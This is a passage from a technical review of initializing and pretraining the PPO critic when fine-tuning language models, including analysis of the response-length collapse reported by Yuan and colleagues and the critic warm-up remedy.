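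*Tulu 3* is the most informative for current practice because its reward came from a verifier. The policy had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. PPO then trained it on tasks with checkable answers, including the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. *Tulu 3* compared two starting points for the critic, and a general reward model gave the highest GSM8K test score and higher average scores. PPO improved on the DPO model with both starting points, but average scores fell with both when the policy moved far from the DPO model.

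The reward model's features are the likelier cause of this result. Scale can't explain it, because a preference score and a verifier's reward have no units in common. A second result in *Tulu 3* also supports this explanation. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's reward brought more noise and did worse than using the verifier alone, even though the same kind of model provided good starting weights.

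In the final 8-billion-parameter run, the entire PPO stage brought modest gains, raising the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8. For all the final runs, the team started the critic from a reward model trained from the Tulu 3 SFT model on the preference data for the 8-billion model. In describing these runs, the team mentions a learning-rate warm-up for the 70-billion model but no separate training of the critic.

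Overall, the comparisons slightly favor the reward model, but they involve fairly short responses. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 run capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and grade-school problems need far fewer. A reward model's bad scores for early prefixes can do little harm in a short solution, so these results are consistent with the failures that Yuan and colleagues report over thousands of tokens.

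### Starting without a reward model

Several open reasoning projects don't use a reward model, either to score responses or to initialize the critic. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) applies PPO directly to 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 base models, without supervised fine-tuning. The policy and critic start from the same base model but don't share weights, and the critic gets a randomly initialized value head. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) uses the same setup to train a model that also takes images as input, except that both networks start from a supervised model. Both papers report stable training with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty.

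These runs show that a critic can work without preference training, but not that this start is better, since neither paper compares it with a reward-model start when describing its setup. The rest of the configuration also made critic errors less harmful. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* uses $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's errors add noise to the policy's updates but no bias.

The critics in both projects also learned much faster than the policies. *Open Vision Reasoner* took one policy step and four critic steps on each batch of 512 prompts with 16 responses each, and the critic's learning rate was five times the policy's. By a crude count, the critic could move 20 times as far per batch. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* gave its critic 12 steps per iteration. Starting the critic from the base model is the least protective part of the recipe, and a run that copies only that part while keeping $\lambda = 0.95$ and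 equal learning rates omits the stronger protections.

Anyone reproducing these runs should be careful with the value head, which both papers describe as having no bias and initial weights drawn uniformly between $-\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{5}$. Taken literally, that gives each weight a standard deviation of 1.29. The hidden state of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 3,584 entries, so if these are around 1 in size, the first predictions would have a standard deviation of about 77, while the reward is small.

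The $\sqrt{5}$ is probably a setting rather than a range. PyTorch, the library in which most of these systems are written, initializes a linear layer by default with a function that takes $\sqrt{5}$ as an argument and draws the weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. The first predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Initializing the head to zero avoids this ambiguity.

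For a run with a learned reward and responses of a few hundred tokens, the evidence favors starting the critic from the reward model, provided that the reward model is good. For long reasoning with a verifier, it is safer to start from the policy's own initial checkpoint, with the value head initialized to zero. For short tasks with a verifier, the *Tulu 3* result is a reason to use a reward model that already exists, but hardly a reason to train one.

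### Offset and scale

Even a well-chosen checkpoint can be wrong for a particular run, most often because its units don't match. The comparison loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so reward models trained on the same data can have very different zero points. Across four random seeds, the reward models of Huang and colleagues had average scores of 2.1 at 1 billion parameters, 0.9 at 2.8 billion and 4.8 at 6.9 billion. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this average had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, so retraining the same model could shift every score by more than the typical spread of 1.4 between responses.

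Developers usually adjust the reward model's scores before PPO. Huang and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written responses averaged zero, as OpenAI had done. Zheng and colleagues subtracted a running mean, divided by a running standard deviation and clipped extreme values. If the developer copies the reward model to create the critic before making such an adjustment, or applies the adjustment outside the reward model, the critic's initial predictions will be on the old scale.

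Suppose a reward model's scores have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9, and one response has a raw score of 6.7. We generously assume that the copied critic predicts this score correctly just before the end of the response.

| Reward in the run | Return the critic should predict | Error of the copied critic | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6.7 | 0 | None |
| Score minus the mean | 1.9 | +4.8 | Subtract 4.8 from the head's bias |
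| Score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 1.0 | +5.7 | Rescale the head |
| Verifier, right answer | 1.0 | +5.7 | Use a new head |

The third correction follows from the form of the head. If the run's reward is $(r - m)/s$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation, then the head that computed $w \cdot h_t + b$ needs the parameters

$$w' = \frac{w}{s}, \qquad b' = \frac{b - m}{s}$$

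This changes only the units of the predictions. It requires a bias term, which the heads in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *Open Vision Reasoner* lack. The correction is made only once, so if the run keeps updating $m$ and $s$, as in the recipe of Zheng and colleagues, the critic has to learn the later changes in units through ordinary training. No such formula exists when the reward comes from a verifier, because a preference score doesn't translate into a probability of being correct. In that case the developer can keep the reward model's layers and replace its head with one initialized to zero.

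Correcting the error through training is slow. With Adam at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3,584 hidden entries of about size 1, the head can shift its prediction by at most about 0.018 per step, so removing an error of 4.8 through the head alone would take around 270 steps. Updates to the deeper layers shorten this, but those steps still go toward learning a constant that the developer could subtract in one line of code.

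The software may also fail to copy the head. If the reward model's file stores the head under a name that the critic's code doesn't expect, many loaders leave the critic's head at random values and print only a warning. One check is to run both networks on the same finished response. If the copy succeeded, both give the same number at the end marker before any rescaling.

### Tokenizer, template and end marker

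A critic has to read the policy's tokens, because PPO needs one value for each of them. A reward model from another family splits text differently. Huang and colleagues saw this when they moved OpenAI's summarization task from GPT-2's tokenizer to Pythia's. Reference summaries limited to 48 GPT-2 tokens had up to 53 Pythia tokens. A program can still decode the policy's response, tokenize it again and get a single score from such a reward model. But it would need an extra rule to match 53 values to 48 tokens.

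Feeding the policy's token IDs directly into a network with a different tokenizer is worse, because it may run without an error. Token 0 is the end marker in Pythia's vocabulary but an exclamation mark in GPT-2's, so a critic built on GPT-2 would process every finished Pythia response as if it ended in an exclamation mark, with most of the earlier words replaced by different ones. The critic should therefore start from a checkpoint that shares the policy's tokenizer, although a reward model from another family can still supply the reward.

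The critic and policy can differ in size without causing this problem. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter critic could process the output of a 175-billion-parameter policy because all the InstructGPT models used the same tokenizer. A smaller critic does have less capacity, and the tests of small critics by Liu and colleagues are relevant to whether that matters.

The chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that surround a conversation, needs the same attention. A reward model trained on one template may give odd outputs on another, and a critic copied from it starts with the same problem. The InternLM2 team deliberately put a domain-specific system prompt before each response for the reward model but not for the critic. The critic could still learn to predict the scores, since the query usually reveals its domain. But its inputs differed from those its starting weights were trained on,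 which adds another source of error at the start.

Using the end marker as padding can cause a less obvious error. Padding tokens are filler that brings all responses in a batch to the same length, and the code of Huang and colleagues reads a response's score at the token just before the first padding token. If the end marker doubled as padding, the code would treat it as the first padding token and read the score one token too early. In their example, it would return 0.24 instead of 0.65, and the critic would train toward a score from a position the reward model was never trained to score. Huang and colleagues use a special padding token and advise against this common practice. Whether the padding goes on the left or the right matters much less, changing the average score of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by about 0.0005.

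Huang and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that reached the length limit without an end marker. This discourages rambling and avoids using a reward model output that was never trained. The reward model's scores don't reflect this rule, so a critic copied from it has to learn from rollouts to predict a value close to −1 for any response that is about to run out of space, whatever its quality. A critic initialized from the SFT model has to learn this too, though its hidden states may carry more information about whether the policy is about to stop.

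### A KL penalty that the reward model never saw

Most runs with a learned reward also charge the policy for moving away from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues introduced the charge into their reward for two purposes: to keep the policy exploring and to keep its responses similar to those on which the reward model had trained. When the charge is part of the reward, the critic has to predict the score minus all the charges still to come:

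$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, r(x, y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_k \mid s_k)} \Big]$$

Here $\beta$ scales the KL penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02, and Huang and colleagues used 0.05. If the policy starts as the SFT model, the penalty is zero at first, so the mismatch appears only as the policy moves away from that model. If a critic trains only on rollouts from the frozen SFT policy, its targets never include the penalty, whichever checkpoint it started from.

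The divergence penalty can become large relative to the reward model's scores. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, the total divergence per response reached about 50 and 85. At $\beta = 0.05$, this gives penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25, while the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7. Both runs failed, with the policy learning to write strings of words without spaces, so these penalties are at the upper end of the range.

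Suppose a total penalty of 2.5 is spread evenly over 53 tokens, about 0.047 each, and the critic still predicts only the reward model's score. Its prediction is then 2.5 too high before the first token and nearly right before the last. A correct critic's prediction would rise by 0.047 after each token as the remaining penalty shrinks, and this rise would cancel the token's penalty in the temporal-difference error. Without the rise, each token's error includes an extra −0.047. At $\lambda = 0.95$, these extra terms add up to about −0.9 in the first token's advantage but only −0.05 in the last token's. Subtracting the batch mean removes the average of this bias but not its slope across token positions, so PPO would discourage early tokens and favor late ones regardless of their quality.

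A critic that keeps training during the run learns to predict the KL penalty from its training targets, so its error stays small as long as the policy changes slowly compared with the critic. Developers can also move the penalty from the reward to the policy's loss, so that the critic only has to predict the reward model's score.

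## Why a reward-model start biases values over long chains of thought

On summaries and grade-school math problems, a critic copied from a reward model usually did at least as well as the alternatives. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance reported that this initialization can fail badly when a model reasons for thousands of tokens. In their ordinary PPO run at $\lambda = 0.95$, responses became much shorter as AIME scores fell.

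The verifier in these runs checked only the final answer, so it did not directly reward shorter responses. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the policy updates caused the shortening. When they plotted advantage against token position, earlier tokens had higher advantages.

This argument doesn't fully rule out the verifier, because training with a verifier that ignores length can still shorten responses if short ones are right more often. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 7,462 tokens on the AIME 2024 problems it got right and 14,269 on those it got wrong. A tight length limit also favors short responses, because a response that gets cut off never reaches an answer. But with the same verifier and the same limit of about 8,000 tokens, GRPO scored 35.8 percent on the AIME and PPO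 scored 5.6 percent. The main difference between the two methods is that GRPO has no critic.

### How low early scores inflate advantages

Preference training fits the reward model's output only at the end marker. In their runs, Yuan and colleagues found that the outputs before that marker were low at the start of a response and rose toward the end. They attribute this to incompleteness, since a response that has barely begun lacks most of what would make it good.

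That explanation is plausible, but the training loss doesn't guarantee it. The loss contains no term for earlier tokens, so low scores there are a side effect of how the network generalizes. How low these scores are and how quickly they rise can differ between reward models. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, instead describes training on the end marker as giving the reward model an incentive to score earlier tokens lower.

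If a critic starts as a copy of the reward model, its predictions rise as the policy writes, which makes the temporal-difference errors before the last token positive. A correct critic's predictions rise after a good token and fall after a bad one, but these changes average to zero from any prefix, because the prefix's value already accounts for every token the policy might write next. A critic whose predictions rise on average therefore gives tokens credit just for adding length.

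The copied predictions can be most wrong in the longest responses. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*S3AC*, 2026) sampled responses from a 35-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning and found that only 5.0 percent of those longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. With rewards of ±1, the prefixes that reach this length have an average value of about 2 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.9, close to the minimum. A critic whose predictions rise with length would predict relatively high values for these prefixes.

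GAE then adds up the positive errors, which inflates the advantages. According to Yuan and colleagues, the errors accumulate along the response, so the advantages of the earliest tokens are inflated the most. The policy comes to favor early tokens and produces shorter responses.

### The bias in numbers

Take a response of 1,000 tokens, and suppose that the policy succeeds half the time whatever it has written so far. With rewards of ±1, the true value of every prefix is 0, and the advantages should average 0 at every position. The copied critic instead predicts −1 before the first token and rises to 0 by the end. The average advantage it produces for token $t$ is pure bias:

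$$b_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l \big(V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big)$$

If the prediction rises by the same amount $d$ at every token, this becomes

$$b_t = d\,\frac{1-\lambda^{\,T-t+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

If the prediction rises steadily from −1 to 0 over 1,000 tokens, $d = 0.001$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the bias is 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 for nearly every token. If the prediction instead rises by 0.8 over the first 200 tokens and by 0.2 over the other 800, the bias is about 0.08 early on and 0.005 later.

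| Token | Steady rise, λ = 0.95 | Fast early rise, λ = 0.95 | Steady rise, λ = 1 | Fast early rise, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the bias depends on how steeply the predictions rise over the next few dozen tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the current prediction, as *TPPO* (2026) also notes, so the bias depends on how far the predictions still have to rise. The bias is much larger at $\lambda = 1$, but it only adds noise to the policy gradient.

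The errors do accumulate as Yuan and colleagues describe, but at $\lambda = 0.95$ the accumulation levels off within a few dozen tokens. If predicted values rose steadily in responses of equal length, the bias would be nearly the same at every position, unlike the trend in their plot. The predictions may have risen faster early in the response, or the trend could come from averaging responses of different lengths. A 500-token response whose predictions rise from −1 to 0 has a bias of 0.04, twice that of a 1,000-token response with the same rise, and only the longer response contributes to the average after token 500.

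All these numbers scale with the size of the rise. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output rose from −4.87 to 0.65 within a single summary. A rise of 5 spread evenly over 1,000 tokens would give a bias of 0.1 at $\lambda = 0.95$, which would far outweigh the effect of the final reward for most of the response.

### From inflated advantages to shorter responses

Yuan and colleagues assert that favoring early tokens leads to shorter responses, but they don't derive it, and this last step is the weakest in the diagnosis. A policy chooses among the possible next tokens at one position, never between an early token and a late one, and every response has early tokens, however long it gets. If the bias raises the advantage of all possible next tokens equally, it cancels out of the average gradient even at $\lambda = 0.95$. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis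 of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) likewise notes that some value errors cancel, while others bias the policy through GAE.

Responses get shorter only if the critic's errors affect stopping and continuing differently. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that they can. Suppose the policy has written 500 tokens and could answer now, with a 30 percent chance of being right, or reason for another 500 tokens, with a 50 percent chance. Suppose it nearly always keeps reasoning, so the true value is close to 0. For simplicity, assume the answer is a single token.

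If the policy answers now, the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction. The reward averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. With the steadily rising critic, the prediction at this point is −0.5, so answering gets an average advantage of +0.1. If the policy keeps reasoning, the final reward is too far away at $\lambda = 0.95$ to noticeably affect the next token's advantage, which is only the bias of 0.02.

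| Critic | λ | Answer now, 30% right | Keep reasoning, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, predicts 0 | 0.95 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Rises steadily, now at −0.5 | 0.95 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Predicts −1 everywhere | 0.95 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Rises steadily, now at −0.5 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.50 |

So at $\lambda = 0.95$, the copied critic makes PPO favor the worse option. Answering immediately closes the whole gap between the low prediction and the reward in one step, while continuing closes it in tiny steps that GAE mostly discounts away. At $\lambda = 1$, GAE credits both options with the full gap, so PPO favors the better one.

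The critic in the third row, which predicts −1 everywhere, doesn't inflate early advantages, yet it favors stopping even more strongly. In this calculation, responses get shorter because the predictions are too low, and the inflated advantages of tokens that continue the reasoning slightly counteract the shortening. The plot of advantages by position may therefore show a symptom of the bad predictions rather than the direct cause of the collapse.

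The pressure to stop is strongest near the beginning. After 50 tokens, the critic with steadily rising values predicts −0.95, and an immediate answer gets a higher advantage than further reasoning if it has more than a 3.5 percent chance of being right. For the critic whose values rise quickly at first, the threshold is 14 percent. This is consistent with *VAPO*, which describes models trained with ordinary PPO ending up answering directly, without reasoning first.

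Real answers take more than one token, which weakens the effect. If the answer in the example takes 20 tokens, the first answer token gets an average advantage of about 0.04 instead of 0.1, which is still twice the 0.02 for continuing. The critic also learns during the run, so the effect fades as its predictions improve. But by then the policy may have stopped producing the long responses it could use to relearn to reason.

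### What advantage normalization would do

Normalizing the advantages over a batch can turn a positive bias into a negative one for later tokens. With the fast early rise at $\lambda = 0.95$, the bias averages about 0.018 over the response. Subtracting this mean leaves a bias of about +0.06 for most of the first 200 tokens and about −0.013 for most of the rest. The standard deviation in this idealized example is about 0.1, so dividing by it gives roughly +0.6 and −0.13.

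PPO would then make most tokens after the first 200 less likely, even in correct responses. Normalization does much less harm with the steady rise, because it leaves nearly every token's advantage close to zero and pushes only the last few dozen below zero.

Subtracting the same number from every advantage also cancels in the average gradient, so normalization alone can't create a preference for stopping. In a finite batch, however, the cancellation is incomplete. If the policy nearly always continues at some position, the batch may contain only continuations there. If their advantages are negative, the update shifts probability to the alternatives, including the end marker, and the batch has no sampled end marker there to offset the shift.

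This is analysis, and it's unclear whether it applies to the ByteDance runs. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *VAPO* mentions normalizing advantages. Yuan and colleagues used verl, an open-source training library, but don't list its setting for advantage normalization. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports normalizing advantages over each batch, but it used $\lambda = 1$. Its responses grew longer during training.

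### A different account of length

Fatemi and colleagues explain changes in length without a badly initialized critic. When $\lambda < 1$, the error at the last token affects only about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, which is 20 at $\lambda = 0.95$. If PPO averages the loss over all $T$ tokens of a response, this error contributes an average advantage of about

$$\frac{R - V(s_T)}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

A long response spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over more tokens, while a short one puts the bonus for a right answer on fewer tokens. The paper concludes that PPO therefore lengthens responses when answers are mostly wrong and shortens them when answers are mostly right.

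In a test of the theory, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. This fits the theory, but it's a correlation on four problems. The theory also compares the loss of long and short responses without deriving which token probabilities change.

Yuan and colleagues trained on past AIME questions and other difficult problems. If most of the early answers were wrong, Fatemi and colleagues' theory predicts longer responses, but response length collapsed. The two accounts are compatible because the theory assumes that the critic's prediction changes little from one token to the next. In the steady-rise example, the prediction changes by only 0.001 per token, but these changes add about 0.02 to the average advantage. The final reward adds 1 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.02 after a right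 answer and subtracts the same amount after a wrong one, so the average advantage is about 0.04 after a right answer and about zero after a wrong one. The critic's rise therefore removes the pressure toward longer responses and doubles the pressure toward shorter ones.

Fatemi and colleagues also assume that the last temporal-difference error has the same sign as the reward. A critic copied from a reward model can violate this assumption. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model gave a score of −1.83 shortly before the end of a summary. If a critic predicted that value before the last token of a wrong answer, and the reward was −1, the error would be −1 − (−1.83) = +0.83, and PPO would reinforce the failure.

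### What the ByteDance runs show

Yuan and colleagues call their combination of critic pretraining and separate $\lambda$ values VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. The table gives AIME scores in percent. The first score column is the success rate on a single attempt, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | Context length | One attempt | 32 attempts |
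|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 8k | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 8k | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO | 8k | 41.9 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 16k | 38.9 | 70.0 |
| VC-PPO | 16k | 48.8 | 73.3 |

The gap between ordinary PPO and VC-PPO is far too large to be noise, but VC-PPO's lead over GRPO is less certain. At the longer context, the lead was about 10 points on a single attempt but only 3.3 points over 32 attempts, which is one problem on a 30-problem test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, 49.4 percent to VC-PPO's 48.8.

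After critic pretraining, the length collapse no longer occurred. This supports the view that the critic caused the collapse, but the published scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Yuan and colleagues write that they removed each of VC-PPO's two components in turn, yet their table has no row in which only the pretraining is missing. VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values scored 29.4 percent on the AIME, compared with 5.6 percent for ordinary PPO.

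That comparison probably changes more than the pretraining. The row has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run elsewhere in the paper that used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If both rows describe the same setup, the improvement from 5.6 to 29.4 reflects both critic pretraining and a $\lambda$ at which the critic's errors no longer bias the policy.

In April 2025, the group ran the missing test in *VAPO*. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model, this time without supervised fine-tuning, using PPO with seven modifications. They then removed the modifications one at a time and measured the average AIME 2024 score over 32 attempts per problem.

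| Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| All seven modifications | 60 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Removing the critic pretraining lowered the score by 49 points, by far the largest drop of the seven, and the model collapsed as it did with ordinary PPO. The critic in that run still learned from full returns ($\lambda = 1$), so better training targets during PPO weren't enough to make up for a bad initialization.

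The policy's $\lambda$ in these runs was closer to 1 than in VC-PPO, but the policy still depended on the critic. *VAPO* sets it to $1 - 1/(0.05\,T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, which is 0.98 at 1,000 tokens. The effective horizon is then 5 percent of the response, whatever its length. If the critic's values rise steadily from −1 to 0, the bias is about 0.05 under this rule, compared with 0.02 at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. The first token still receives almost none of the final reward.

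The full method reached 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, but *VAPO* reports no repeats for the ablations. The 49-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the exact score of 11 is less certain. Both papers come from overlapping teams at ByteDance and use the same base model, so they aren't independent replications of each other.

Neither paper gives details of the reward model, such as its size, its training data or whether that data included long reasoning. A reward model trained only on short chat responses might behave much worse on a 10,000-token solution than one trained on complete chains of thought. Developers therefore can't tell from these papers how strong the bias would be with their own reward model.

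The ablation also doesn't show which error caused the collapse, because pretraining changes the critic's average prediction, its scale and its trend over the response at the same time. Neither paper reports a run that corrects only the average, for example by adjusting the head's bias. Such a run would show whether the rise along the response does harm by itself.

The results are evidence against using a critic initialized from a reward model without pretraining it first. They don't show that a reward model is a bad checkpoint to start from, because the run that reached 60 also started its critic from one, then trained it for 50 steps before the first policy update. Neither paper compares this with starting the critic from the policy's own checkpoint, so either start could be better once both critics have been pretrained.

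### Evidence from other groups

No group outside ByteDance appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the failure with a critic initialized from a reward model. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, criticize the follow-up method on theoretical grounds but report no experiments. Other groups have tested parts of the diagnosis, and their results show that long reasoning doesn't always make PPO collapse.

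The clearest counterexample is *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which trained the same Qwen2.5-32B base model and describes no critic warm-up. With a critic initialized from the base model and $\lambda = 1$, responses still grew longer and the model reached 48.1 percent on AIME 2024. This is close to VC-PPO's 48.8 percent, but the two methods can't be ranked directly because their training data differed.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also compared values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8, while with $\lambda = 0.95$ it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length was unstable. Training was therefore less stable at 0.95 even with a critic that wasn't initialized from a reward model, but *Open-Reasoner-Zero* describes no collapse into short answers. This suggests that starting from a reward model made a known weakness of low $\lambda$ worse. The comparison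 with the ByteDance runs is only rough, because *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also updated its critic many more times.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar effect of $\lambda$ in a model with 16 billion parameters (2.4 billion active) trained on a standard math dataset. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in the Logic-RL project, PPO at $\lambda = 1$ beat GRPO on logic puzzles, though on only one dataset.

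These results show that $\lambda$ is a joint cause of the collapse. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also warns that a critic's systematic errors can dominate in long responses when $\lambda$ is fixed below 1. In its experiments, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on held-out problems then declined. With $\lambda = 1$, held-out performance did not decline, but learning was slower.

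A critic can also start badly without being initialized from a reward model. *T1* (2026) trains agents that work in a computer terminal, using a separate critic with the policy's architecture and a value head. Without warm-up, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6, meaning that the variance of its errors was about 35 times that of the returns, and was negative at 30 of 58 logged steps. With warm-up, explained variance was never negative and leveled off between 0.71 and 0.86. *T1* uses $\lambda = 1$, so errors of this size add a lot of noise but don't create the bias toward stopping.

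Critic pretraining has since spread beyond ByteDance. Shen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory pretrain critics with newly initialized heads on rewards of ±1, and their 35-billion-parameter model sustained responses of more than 20,000 tokens. They don't include a run without pretraining, so they show that it works in their system but not that it was necessary.

Even a trained critic can retain some length bias. When *Unlocking the Critic* used a trained critic's predictions as the reward, the policy learned to exploit this bias, which could make responses longer or shorter. The policy can exploit a critic's errors far more when the critic provides the reward than when it is used to compute advantages, so the same bias would probably matter less in ordinary PPO.

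The most useful missing experiment would initialize one critic from a reward model and another from the policy's checkpoint, then run PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ without pretraining either critic, keeping everything else equal. If only the first run collapsed, the reward model would be the cause. If both collapsed, the problem would be starting with any critic that hasn't been pretrained at a low $\lambda$. Pretraining the critic addresses the problem in both cases, so a developer with a copied reward model doesn't need to wait for the result.

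## Training the critic before the first policy update

Critic warm-up corrects the critic before its errors can affect the policy. Yuan and colleagues call this step value pretraining, and their follow-up, *VAPO*, uses the same procedure.

### The procedure

The developer first freezes the policy that PPO will start from, usually the SFT policy. This policy answers prompts from the training set, and the verifier or reward model scores each response. The critic predicts a value at every token, and regression moves each prediction toward the response's final score. The developer repeats this with fresh responses until the value loss and explained variance level off, then saves the critic's weights and unfreezes the policy.

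```
policy = load(policy_checkpoint)            # frozen during this phase
critic = load(critic_checkpoint)            # with a value head

for step in 1 .. warmup_steps:
    prompts   = next_batch(training_prompts)
    responses = sample(policy, prompts)
    R         = score(prompts, responses)   # one number per response

    V = critic(prompts, responses)          # one number per token
    log value_loss(V, R) and explained_variance(V, R)

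    for batch in minibatches(prompts, responses, R):
        loss = average over tokens of 0.5 * (critic(batch) - R)^2
        update the critic to reduce the loss

save the critic's weights
unfreeze the policy and start PPO
```

The code logs both metrics before it updates the critic, so they are computed on responses the critic hasn't trained on. If the code logged them after the update, they would partly measure memorization.

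Yuan and colleagues and *VAPO* both advise training the critic until the value loss and explained variance reach "sufficiently low values". The wording is evidently a slip, because the loss should be low but explained variance should be high.

The value of a prefix depends on everything that affects how the response ends, so the warm-up should use the same sampling temperature, length limit and scoring rule as the PPO run. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained with contexts of both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A response that has reached 7,500 tokens without an answer will probably fail at the shorter limit but still has plenty of room at the longer one, where a critic trained at the shorter limit would undervalue it.

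### Why the target uses λ = 1

PPO code usually computes the critic's target by adding the GAE advantage to the critic's current prediction. With $\gamma = 1$ and one final reward, this works out to

$$\hat V_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,V_\phi(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}R$$

The weights add up to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the final reward. The reward's weight is $\lambda^{T-t}$, the same factor that shrinks it in the advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 tokens from the end, this weight is about 0.006. If a critic copied from a reward model outputs about −3 throughout the middle of a response, its targets there will also be about −3, whether the answer was right or wrong.

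The reward reaches early tokens slowly. Suppose a critic starts at 0 everywhere and, in each round, fits its targets perfectly before the code recomputes them. After the first round, the critic's values reflect much of the reward only at prefixes within about 20 tokens of the end. Each further round extends this by roughly another 20 tokens, which is $1/(1-\lambda)$. A prefix 10,000 tokens from the end would need about 500 rounds. A real network may need fewer because it can generalize from late prefixes to early ones, although this can also spread its errors.

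At $\lambda = 1$, the sum disappears and the target is $R$ at every token. Yuan and colleagues point out that this also makes training more stable. The critic regresses on fixed targets, whereas at a lower $\lambda$ every update to the critic also changes its targets.

The drawback is that the targets are noisy, because each is a single outcome instead of an average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this noise harms regression less than it harms policy updates. They keep the critic at $\lambda = 1$ after the warm-up and use a lower value only for the policy. With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, AIME scores were 34.3 percent for a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3 for 0.95, 41.9 for 0.99 and 29.4 for 1.

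With this target, the critic makes 10,000 predictions for a 10,000-token response but learns from only one outcome. The amount of data in a warm-up is therefore closer to the number of responses than to the number of tokens.

### How long to train

During Yuan and colleagues' warm-up, the value loss fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. They interpret the fast stage as the critic matching the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as it learning which tokens help. The loss curve alone can't confirm that the critic learned which tokens help, since a critic could also lower its loss by learning which problems are hard.

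The slow stage is easy to miss on a plot of the value loss. With rewards of ±1 and half the responses succeeding, the copied critic that predicts −4.87 has a loss of 12.4, and a critic that predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5. A critic with no average error and an explained variance of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. On a plot that starts at 12.4, the drop from 0.5 to 0.25 looks flat, although it reflects everything the critic learns about distinguishing prefixes. A useful reference line is $2p(1-p)$, the loss of the best constant prediction for a success rate $p$.

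Yuan and colleagues tested different warm-up lengths by starting PPO from critics saved at different steps. The table gives the policies' scores after 100 steps of policy training. GPQA is the set of science questions, and Codeforces is a set of programming contest problems.

| Benchmark | 50 critic-only steps | 100 critic-only steps | 150 critic-only steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
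| AIME, 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend training the critic for 100 steps and suggest that longer training may overfit. The evidence that 50 steps were too few is fairly good, because all four scores rose between 50 and 100. The evidence for overfitting at 150 is weak, because only the single-attempt AIME score fell, the other three barely moved, and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor the critic's loss on problems it hadn't seen. The comparison also stops early in policy training, so it doesn't show whether the three runs would have ended at different scores.

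Overfitting is still a risk, especially when the training set is small and problems repeat. The critic can memorize that the policy usually fails a certain problem instead of learning to recognize a failing solution. Its predictions look accurate until the policy starts to solve that problem. To detect this, the developer can hold out a few hundred prompts from the warm-up and track the value loss on responses to them. If that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, an earlier checkpoint is the better starting point.

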